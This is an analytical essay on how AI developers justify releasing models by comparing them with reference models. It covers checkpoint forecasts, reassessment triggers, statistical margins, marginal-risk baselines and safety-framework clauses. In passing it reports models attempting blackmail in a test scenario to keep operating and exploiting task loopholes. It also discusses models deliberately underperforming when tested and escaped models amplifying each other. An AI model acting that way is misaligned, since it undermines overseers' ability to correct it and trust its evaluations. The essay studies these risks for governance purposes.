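Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An applicant should predict the test scores of several checkpoints in advance and agree with the reviewer on a ceiling based on the reference model's scores. Suppose the reference model for Alder, the hypothetical company, solves 60 percent of a set of 500 hacking exercises. Alder predicts that its new model will solve about 39 percent after using half its compute, and 53 percent at the end. At the halfway point, the model solves 48 percent. That is well below the ceiling, but if the second half adds 14 points, as Alder predicted, the model will finish at 62 percent. The reviewer should ask for a new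 forecast immediately rather than wait for the model to reach 60 percent.

Scores from the middle of a run can be too low. An unfinished base model is bad at following instructions, so testers have to fine-tune a copy briefly to see what it can do. Developers also usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of pre-training, which tends to produce a late improvement. Post-training can then add far more, and it raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a mathematics test by 55 points. The checks should therefore continue through post-training, with an extra one whenever the developer introduces a new method or a new kind of task.

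Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's safety framework at the time, included a check of this kind. If a model needed stronger protection against theft than Anthropic could yet provide, the company promised not to train another equally capable model. It would compare any model in pre-training with the one it couldn't protect, and pause the run if the new model became as capable. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic says it generally tests several snapshots of a model and considers the trend during training as well as the results for the versions it might release.

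### Anthropic's rules for full assessment

Developers also use comparison to decide which models need expensive testing. Under version 2 of its policy, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic gave each model a preliminary assessment. It then required a comprehensive one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of these was enough:

- The model's results on automated tests in risky areas had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them.
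- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out capabilities had accumulated.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could still order an assessment.

Anthropic defined effective compute by results rather than by multiplying inputs, so it could apply the rule to a model whose efficiency gain nobody had estimated in advance. The reference changed only after a comprehensive assessment, so small updates could not add up to more than a fourfold gain without triggering another assessment.

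Fourfold is still a large gap. A company that kept its training compute constant and tripled its efficiency every year would take about 15 months to reach a fourfold gain ($\ln 4/\ln 3 \approx 1.26$ years), so the six-month limit would usually come first. Anthropic measured that limit in calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of the improvements themselves. But post-training can change a model substantially in much less than six months. DeepSeek released R1-Zero less than a month after V3, the base model it started from. Under Anthropic's rule, R1-Zero might have met neither condition, because the policy defined effective compute in terms of a pretrained model's performance. A full assessment would then have depended on the officer's discretion.

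The first version of the policy, from 2023, set the time limit at three months and required a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's (2026) page on the policy's history lists problems the company had found with these rules by October 2024. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it make several attempts. For one kind of risk, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company concluded that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its methods, and dropped the sixfold figure.

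Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has no fourfold trigger either. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

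The new trigger determines when Anthropic must publish an analysis, not when it must run tests. It has no numerical threshold, so Anthropic can respond to a dangerous new skill that barely affects average performance, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the company has applied the trigger correctly. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, which might be long after the model became more dangerous. Since an analysis in a system card counts, the reference can move up with every release, even if that analysis is mainly a comparison with an earlier model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

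In one case, Anthropic chose a fixed reference, Claude Opus 4.5. By February 2026, it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. Anthropic explains that it had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5.

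A check on finished models can also come too late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents that Anthropic issued in November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A day later, the company stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A reviewer who looked only at the released model would have missed the company's forecast.

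### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules

The other two companies also started with numbers and later replaced them with descriptions.

| Company | Early rule for repeating tests | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or three months of post-training gains (2023) | A public risk analysis for a "significantly more capable" model (2026) |
| OpenAI | More than twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | A plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability that existing safeguards do not cover (2025) |
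| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning (2024) | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (2025) |

OpenAI's later rule, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, applied to every frontier model OpenAI planned to release, and to small updates and distilled models if their capabilities had increased by an unexpectedly large amount. Google DeepMind's rule, from September 2025, applied to later versions of a model it had already assessed.

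Of the three rules, OpenAI's 2025 rule arguably focused most closely on what matters, because it was based on whether the existing safeguards were still enough. A small gain in virology might require new tests even if a large gain in poetry did not. But a company can't know whether an update has made a model unexpectedly capable until it tests the update. All these rules therefore depend on a small first round of tests, run on every model, that is good enough to show which ones need further testing.

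### System cards that rely on comparison

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 is the clearest example of a developer limiting its obligations by comparing a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic had assessed Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When it released Opus 4.1 in August, it stated that the model met neither condition for a comprehensive assessment, so its policy did not require new evaluations. Readers could check the six-month condition from the dates, but Anthropic gave no estimate of effective compute to support its conclusion about the fourfold condition.

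Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 anyway, and most of the behavioural results supported its claim that the model was similar to Opus 4. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent of harmful requests, compared with 97.27 percent for Opus 4, and the margins of error did not overlap. An automated auditor also held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model. Opus 4.1 cooperated with severe misuse about 25 percent less often, but it did slightly worse on some tests for exploiting loopholes in tasks. In a simulated scenario where blackmail was the only way for the model to keep operating, Anthropic found no significant difference between the two. Both attempted blackmail at rates the company considered concerning, so their similarity in this respect does not show that either model was safe.

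Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and then interpreted the results by comparing them with those of other models. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model, and that catastrophic risk remained low. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most tests of hacking, but substantially behind Mythos Preview. This argument is stronger than the one for Opus 4.1 because Anthropic had measured that the new model fell between two others.

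However, the reference model, Mythos Preview, was not available to the general public, while Opus 4.8 was. Anthropic therefore analyzed two further risks, that Opus 4.8 might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments. Anthropic had also changed its policy since assessing Mythos Preview, so that the threshold for help with novel biological weapons now required a model to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic called this a clarification, but Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that the new threshold was strictly harder to reach. If so, this does not affect the finding that Opus 4.8 is less capable than Mythos Preview, but it could affect whether the risk from Mythos Preview was acceptable.

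Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 similarly concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier set by the company's larger models. But Anthropic rated the risk of misaligned behaviour as higher than for earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. A reviewer's answer about how the risk had changed would depend on whether she compared Sonnet 5 with its predecessor or with the most capable model.

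Comparison also supports claims about properties that are hard to test directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. But the report lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the reference model answers 60 percent of 500 questions correctly and the new model answers 62 percent of another 500 of the same difficulty. The measured difference is 2 points, but part of it may be due to which questions each model happened to get. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the true difference, in percentage points, is

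$$2+1.645\sqrt{\frac{60\times 40}{500}+\frac{62\times 38}{500}}\approx 7.$$

The new model could therefore be about 7 points better, or slightly worse. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are much smaller than this, since experts have to write the tasks. Cybench, a well-known hacking benchmark, has 40 tasks. If both models scored about 60 percent on 40 independent tasks, the upper bound on the new model's advantage would be about 18 points.

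To rule out a gain of more than 3 points, the whole interval has to fit below 3. Even if the two models are truly equal, the applicant needs a large test to have an 80 percent chance of showing this:

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2\times 60\times 40}{3^2}\approx 3{,}300\text{ questions per model.}$$

The first number in the brackets sets a 5 percent limit on the chance of wrongly clearing a model that is 3 points better than the reference. The second gives a model equal to the reference an 80 percent chance of passing. Reducing the margin from 3 points to 1 would multiply the number of questions needed by nine, to about 30,000.

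The easiest improvement is to give both models the same questions. The comparison then depends on how often one model succeeds where the other fails. If this happens on 20 percent of the questions, with each model succeeding on half of those, the test needs only about 1,400 questions instead of 3,300. A company can easily do this if it has kept its reference model, but not if it has only a competitor's published average.

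Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may answer differently each time. But asking ten different questions is more useful than asking one question ten times, because repeats provide little information about tasks outside the test.

### Why the rule needs a margin

The simplest rule would require the new model to score no higher than the reference on any benchmark. An identical model would have about a 50 percent chance of passing this test on one benchmark, ignoring ties. It would pass on all of ten independent benchmarks about once in 1,000 tries ($0.5^{10}=1/1{,}024$), so the applicant could deliver exactly the model it promised and almost certainly fail.

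To have an 80 percent chance of passing with 500 questions per benchmark, the new model's true score would have to be about 6 points lower on every benchmark. A developer could aim for that, but the rule would then be much stricter than "no more capable". California's requirement of lower scores on all relevant benchmarks had this problem. The EU code partly avoids it by allowing a negligible margin of error, although it gives no number.

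A reviewer applying a 3-point margin can clear a model if its measured gain is at most 3 points, or only if the upper bound on the gain is at most 3 points. A model that is truly 3 points better passes a single test half the time under the first rule and 5 percent of the time under the second. The second rule is better because it puts the burden of proof on the applicant. It also gives the applicant a reason to run larger tests, whereas a margin that grew with the measurement error would give the applicant a reason to run smaller ones.

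The second rule is still hard to pass when there are many benchmarks. With 3,300 questions on each of ten independent benchmarks, a model equal to the reference has an 80 percent chance of passing each one but only about an 11 percent chance of passing all ten. Raising the overall chance to 80 percent would take about 7,100 questions per model on each benchmark, or 71,000 in total. If the reviewer instead combined the benchmarks into one score for each of the EU code's four risks, about 5,600 questions per risk, or 22,500 in total, would give the same overall chance. She would then have to check that no combined score hid a dangerous specialty.

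Testing the same model repeatedly weakens any of these rules. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a model, ten attempts with fresh questions have about a 40 percent chance of wrongly clearing it at least once. The applicant and the reviewer should therefore choose the tests, the margin and the number of attempts before training ends, and the applicant should report every attempt.

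The margin should depend on what the gain would let someone do. A 3-point gain may be negligible on a general knowledge test. But if the reference model completes 1 percent of realistic cyberattacks and the new model completes 4 percent, the gain is within a 3-point margin even though attacks succeed four times as often. When successes are rare, the reviewer should limit the ratio of the new model's success rate to the reference model's. If both models actually succeed 1 percent of the time, showing that the new model's rate has not doubled to 2 percent would take about 1,200 attempts per model.

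### What the scores can miss

A benchmark on which the reference model already scores 97 percent can hardly detect improvement. If the remaining 3 percent of the questions have faulty answer keys, a much stronger model will also score about 97 percent and pass the check. Tests that are too hard can also hide improvement. If both models fail all 50 attempts, each could still have a true success rate of nearly 6 percent. The reviewer should include some tests on which the reference model succeeds about half the time, replace them as models improve, and test the reference again on the new questions.

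An average score can hide a large gain in one subject. If the new model gains 10 points in biology and loses 2 points in each of nine other subjects, its average falls by 0.8 points. A reviewer who looked only at the average would clear a model that might be much more dangerous. Anthropic's fourfold rule had the same weakness, since the company planned to measure effective compute on a weighted combination of datasets, and the weights would have determined how much a gain in one area could count.

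Differences in safeguards can also distort a comparison of capabilities. Opus 4.1 refused harmful requests more often than Opus 4, so a test that left those refusals in place could have understated its capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 policy required comprehensive assessments to include model versions without the safety training that leads to such refusals. A reviewer should insist on tests of such versions of both models, with equal effort to draw out their capabilities. A separate test with the safeguards on can show how well they work.

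Weak testing of the reference model causes two errors. Suppose testers gave the reference one attempt per task in 2025 and it solved 40 percent. A year later, they gave the new model 16 attempts per task and it solved 48 percent. The new model appeared to be 8 points better, but when the testers reran the reference with 16 attempts, it solved 50 percent. The new model is therefore within the limit. But the reference is also more capable than anyone knew when they judged its risk acceptable, so the reviewer has to revisit that judgement before using it to clear another model.

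Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic found slightly more signs of this in Opus 4.1 than in Opus 4. If a new model deliberately does badly on tests and the reference did not, the comparison will make the new model look safer than it is. Adding more questions would reduce random error but not this bias. The reviewer could compare the scores with the training loss and the model's performance on ordinary work. If a model writes excellent software but fails easy hacking exercises, the mismatch needs an explanation.

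Even a good assessment of the reference can become outdated. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic misalignment from very low to low, because uncertainty had grown after the disclosure of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

### When a model overshoots

A model has overshot if it fails the agreed comparison, and a run is heading for an overshoot if a checkpoint beats the forecast by more than measurement error can explain. In either case, the developer should secure the latest checkpoint and pause training until the question is settled. A false alarm is plausible when there are many benchmarks, so the first result should not be treated as final. The developer can check it with one larger test, agreed in advance.

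If Alder rents 16,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a pause that leaves them idle costs about $770,000 a day. The company will be tempted to explain away a bad result unless everyone has accepted beforehand that a pause is possible. In 2025, Anthropic promised to rehearse such pauses and to warn its staff that they might happen. Under its current policy, it promises to "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety, but commits to delays only in scenarios that depend on its competitors.

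Anthropic has recently shown that it is willing to delay its models for safety. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Neither decision was a response to a failed comparison, and the company said that no specific incident had caused the training delay. Delaying training before it starts is also easier than pausing it midway, when the chips are already running.

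An overshoot that appears only after training is more dangerous, because someone could already steal or use the finished model. To avoid the 30-day security gap in SB 1047, the developer should protect every finished model as if it had overshot until testing is complete. Until then, only the testers should have access, and the company should not use the model to write code or do research. Anthropic's 2025 policy suggested storing a model's weights on an isolated network if the company could not yet meet its usual security standard, and deleting them if no interim measure was enough.

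A developer might be able to release the model with restrictions. Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects, and the company later did this with Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 answers queries on some sensitive topics instead, in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, was initially available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was more capable than any earlier model on general release, so the restrictions did not make a comparative argument valid, and Anthropic needed to argue that the safeguards were good enough.

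An applicant whose model exceeds the reference in some area can no longer rely on the comparison there, and has to complete the full assessment it had hoped to avoid. Alternatively, it could go back to an earlier checkpoint that passes, as long as it deletes the later ones or keeps them secure. The reviewer should be wary if the applicant trains the model further to reduce its score. This may only teach the model to refuse or to fail the test, and someone with the weights could probably reverse that training.

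An overshoot in hacking is evidence that the applicant's inputs did not limit capability as expected. It does not automatically invalidate a comparison in biology, but the reviewer should find out why it happened before accepting the other results. She should also take the size of the error into account in the next application. If Alder's last three forecasts were too low by 2, 5 and 9 points, its next one should include a safety margin of at least 9 points.

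## From equal capability to equal risk

Even if Alder's finished model passes every test and is no more capable than Birch's, Alder still has to defend premise 4, that equal capability, with equal safeguards and equal use, means no materially greater risk. The premise is plausible for a criminal who already uses Birch's model and gains nothing from a second one that does the same things. It is less plausible for bad medical advice, or for a model that escapes its developer's control, because a second model creates another chance for either to happen.

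### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Much of the thinking about marginal risk in AI began with open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023) identified the critical question for these models as how much risk they add to what closed models or older technology already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) then broke the question into six steps, adapted from computer security.

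1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps using AI themselves.
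6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Alder could complete the first three steps before training, since they describe a world without its model. The fourth would depend on Alder's forecast of the model's capabilities.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete. They concluded that none of the six, on its own, showed that open models increase risk, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

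Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. The first was software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had such tools, and so did defenders, who also had better access to their own systems. The group knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find such flaws, and judged the marginal risk to be low.

The second case was fake sexual images of real people. These too existed before open models. People had long made them with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000. But open models let non-experts make images of a specific person with little effort, sometimes on a phone, and nobody could recall the models once they had spread. The marginal risk was considerable. An applicant can't defend premise 4 just by showing that a harm was already possible, because making a harm easier to cause may make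 it much more common.

The low rating for finding security flaws assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. That was reasonable in early 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is not an open model, but anyone citing the 2024 result for a new open model would have to redo the analysis.

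The framework has limits that matter for premise 4. It covers known kinds of deliberate misuse but not AI takeover scenarios, so a good result would support the premise for only some kinds of harm. It also provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

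Suppose the yearly probability of a certain biological attack is 0.10 percent without AI, 0.50 percent with today's models, and 0.52 percent once Alder releases its own. Then

$$\text{pre-AI: } 0.52-0.10=0.42 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{post-AI: } 0.52-0.50=0.02 \text{ points}.$$

Both figures are correct. The first is the total danger that all AI models have created, and the second is the difference that Alder's release makes. A comparative argument is about that difference, so it can succeed even if the total danger is far too high.

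Neither figure determines who is responsible for the existing danger. Birch and another company, Cedar, might have equally capable models, either of which an attacker could use. If only one company withdrew its model, attackers would use the other's and the probability would stay at 0.50 percent. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, even though withdrawing both models would lower the probability by 0.40 percentage points.

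Alaga and Chen warn that post-AI baselines can lead to drift. They want developers to state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A single applicant could easily state its baseline but could hardly reduce the total risk alone.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models could be valuable, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It also rejects approving each open release by comparison with the developer's previous one.

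A post-AI baseline also needs a precise definition. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that it could include the company's own models or only its competitors', and even models that competitors are expected to release. This last option is dangerous because two companies could each justify a reckless release by pointing to the release they expect from the other. For example, Alder could argue in February that its model will add little risk because Birch will release a similar one in March, while Birch uses Alder's plans to justify the March release.

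A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that a standard set in, say, 2023 and never adjusted could hold back careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards. It adds that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

A reviewer could ask for both the total risk and the increase from the new model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to estimate the total. Analysts break a scenario into parameters and estimate each one for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. They can then repeat the estimates with the models included. For a comparative argument, the reviewer would also need estimates for a world with the reference model but without the new one. If the total risk was already intolerable,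 she would know that the small increase was not the main problem.

### Less review or weaker safeguards

Companies compare their models with others for two different purposes. Alder might argue that its model adds nothing new and therefore needs less review. Or it might argue that it can weaken its own safeguards because those on Birch's model are weak.

Reducing review leaves the safeguards in place, but if the argument for it is wrong, Alder may miss a danger that a full assessment would have found. Weakening the safeguards removes protection that may have been working, so a mistake in the argument for that does harm even if Alder understood its own model perfectly.

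The two arguments also need different reference models. To justify less review, a developer cites a model whose risk someone has judged acceptable, as the EU code requires for its "safe reference models". A developer that wants to weaken safeguards instead cites a model that is dangerous because it is poorly protected by its own developer. The second argument therefore lacks premise 1, that the reference model's risk is acceptable, and shows at most that Alder would not make a bad situation much worse.

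GovAI finds this second use unusual compared with practice in other industries. An airline, for example, would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. GovAI is also unsure whether the EU AI Act allows companies to reason this way about safeguards against misuse and accidents. The code does allow a comparison with open models for protection against theft.

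### What the companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and GovAI found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives those six companies' clauses, with Anthropic's updated to 2026.

| Company | What it compares its model with | What the comparison could change | Date of wording |
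|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's highly capable model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI's own safeguards for that capability | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | Protection against theft | September 2025 |
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the "critical" threshold | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open models | The model's capability rating | February 2025 |
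| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches a capability threshold | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Other developers' AI systems | Whether to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high | July 2026 |

Anthropic's wording is in force. OpenAI's clause is in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI still called that framework the foundation of its approach in May (OpenAI, 2026) and applied it to Astra on 1 September. But according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was already rewriting the framework by then, so the clause may not last. The other four entries are current as of October 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

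OpenAI's clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the company's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions GovAI quotes, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim.

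Fortune (2025) described the clause as a willingness to consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above medium risk. Fortune reported that the policy changes as a whole divided safety experts. The clause's conditions are stricter than Fortune's description suggests, but the clause is broader in one respect, because the rival only has to have developed the model, not released it. If the public cannot use the rival's model, it has not made misuse any easier, and OpenAI would have little reason to relax its safeguards against misuse.

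In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a provision for adjusting security. The Frontier Model Forum quotes an earlier version of this provision, which referred to widely available models that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. The September version refers to public models with weaker security and omits the condition about severe risks. Read literally, it means Google DeepMind could now cite a badly protected model that had already done harm.

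**Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.** Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and it classifies a model as critical only if the scenario would not occur without it. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is unique, so this test, applied strictly, would classify both as below critical. GovAI notes that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft considers what its model adds to currently available tools, which it says include open models. Amazon considers whether its model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, and those tools might include other models.

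Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. A broader clause, added in October 2024, allowed it to lower its own safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding only a small amount of risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

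Anthropic dropped the clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, though it kept the safeguards it already had. According to GovAI, the old policy committed Anthropic to strong future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. The new one makes weaker commitments, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets a procedure for marginal-risk arguments. If the company determines that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution, its Risk Report must cover four topics:

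- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the report needs explicit approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Trust is an independent body that helps choose the board.

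This is the most useful safeguard in any of the six policies against a convenient comparison. It takes the final decision away from the executives under the most pressure to release, and forces the company to admit that the total risk is high. Its weakness is that Anthropic decides when the rule applies. The policy does not define a "major role", so Anthropic could describe the comparison in its report as one consideration among several and avoid the extra approval.

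### When the risk of misuse stays the same

A company that wants to rely on a rival's weaker safeguards must first find out what the rival's model can do and what safeguards it has. GovAI doubts that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether its own model needed them. A rival's model is harder to judge, especially if the rival keeps some safeguards secret. Companies have occasionally evaluated each other's models, which could help.

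GovAI argues that even if the company gets all this right, the risk of misuse stays the same only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

Suppose 100 people want help with a biological attack. Eighty of them use Alder's model because it is better known, and twenty use Birch's, which is equally capable. Alder's safeguards stop 99 percent of those who try, and Birch's stop 50 percent. Alder is now considering weaker safeguards that would stop 60 percent, which is still more than Birch's.

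| Situation | People who get help before | People who get help after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 11 | 42 |
| Everyone tries both, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently | 50 or 51 | 70 |
| Everyone tries both, and anyone who beats Alder's safeguards can beat Birch's | 50 | 50 |
| Birch's model has no safeguards, and everyone tries it | 100 | 100 |

If nobody switches, Alder's change almost quadruples the number of successful attackers. Even if attackers can switch freely, some of the increase remains, because a second set of weak safeguards gives them another chance to get through. The risk stays level only if everyone who succeeds with Alder's model would have succeeded with Birch's anyway. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is therefore not enough without its other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase.

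GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable. People may not realise that a dangerous model exists, particularly if nobody has published what it can do. Switching is usually easy, but running an open model takes hardware and some skill, so a person who already uses Alder's service might not bother. If Alder weakened its safeguards, that person would not need to switch.

GovAI thinks the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more together than either can alone. Suppose an attack has two stages. Alder's model succeeds at the first stage 90 percent of the time and at the second stage 10 percent of the time, while Birch's has the opposite strengths. Both average 50 percent, so they would look equal in a comparison of average scores. Either model alone completes the attack 9 percent of the time ($0.9 \times 0.1$). Someone who uses the better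 model for each stage succeeds 81 percent of the time.

This problem affects the comparative argument even if Alder keeps its safeguards as strong as Birch's. A reviewer should therefore have testers use the new model and the reference together on some dangerous tasks, and compare the result with what the reference can do alone. If the pair does much better, the new model has added risk without being more capable overall.

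### Accidents and loss of control

For accidents such as harmful health advice, the number of people who use a model matters more than whether they could have used another. Suppose Birch's model has 100 million users and causes one serious injury a year for every million of them, or 100 a year. Alder's equally capable model causes injuries at the same rate and attracts 50 million users, 20 million of whom leave Birch. There are now 130 million users and 130 injuries a year, so Alder has added 30. If all of Alder's users had come from Birch, it would have added none.

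The applicant should estimate how many users will be new, as well as the total. The new users may also benefit from the model, but that bears on whether the risk is worth taking, and the applicant should make that argument openly.

The premise is weakest for loss of control. Suppose each model independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of ten models does so is

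$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%.$$

The tenth model adds about 0.91 percentage points of risk ($0.99^9 \times 0.01$), almost as much as the first model's 1 point, even though its developer could point to nine equally dangerous models already in use. GovAI worries that several escaped models could increase the risk further by amplifying each other's behaviour or exchanging code and strategies.

The assumption of independence is too strong, as a footnote to the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* acknowledges. Developers use similar technology, so if one model is dangerous, the others are more likely to be dangerous too. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the standard training method has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each model still has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, but the chance that at least one of ten models does so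 is now about 6.5 percent ($0.1 \times (1-0.9^{10})$), of which the tenth model adds about 0.39 percentage points.

This correlation helps an applicant whose model closely resembles the reference model, since the two are likely to share any flaws. But the added risk is zero only if the new model would never fail unless the old one did. That is unlikely when different people use the two models for different tasks, and when a failure may depend on the situation as well as the training.

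The post mainly criticizes the use of marginal risk as an excuse. Its example is a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. This would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were equally careless. GovAI mentions that biosecurity researchers do sometimes reason at the margin, and may regard one more laboratory working with a known virus as a relatively small added risk. However, they do so under strict oversight. Another laboratory may also add little knowledge about the virus while adding another place from which it could escape.

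A commenter on the post gave an example of how a small marginal risk can mislead when the total risk is extreme. Suppose each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first such AI has a 90 percent chance of doing so. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72 percent. A second raises it to 86.4 percent and a third to 89.28 percent, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. That increase is small because the first two developers have already made catastrophe very likely, which means the same project looks safer on this measure when the existing danger is greater.

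### The race to the bottom

If companies set their safeguards by looking at their competitors, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. GovAI warns that if one company lowers its safeguards, many others could quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Suppose five companies each stop 99 percent of attempts at misuse, and one of them cuts this to 60 percent to save money. A rule requiring the others to stay more protective than that company would still let each of them fall to 61 percent. The last company to do so could argue that it was adding little risk because four poorly protected models already existed, even though the five changes together would have greatly increased the risk.

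The risk that companies accept could also grow gradually as they use each other's models as baselines, even if none suddenly defects. GovAI points out that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release a model below its critical threshold, which may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Other companies that use Meta's models as a baseline could then weaken theirs.

Anthropic replies that strict commitments by one company are also risky. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI agrees that this collective action problem is real. It also thinks Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive to avoid a pause by arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. But GovAI fears other companies will use Anthropic's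 change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding similar transparency.

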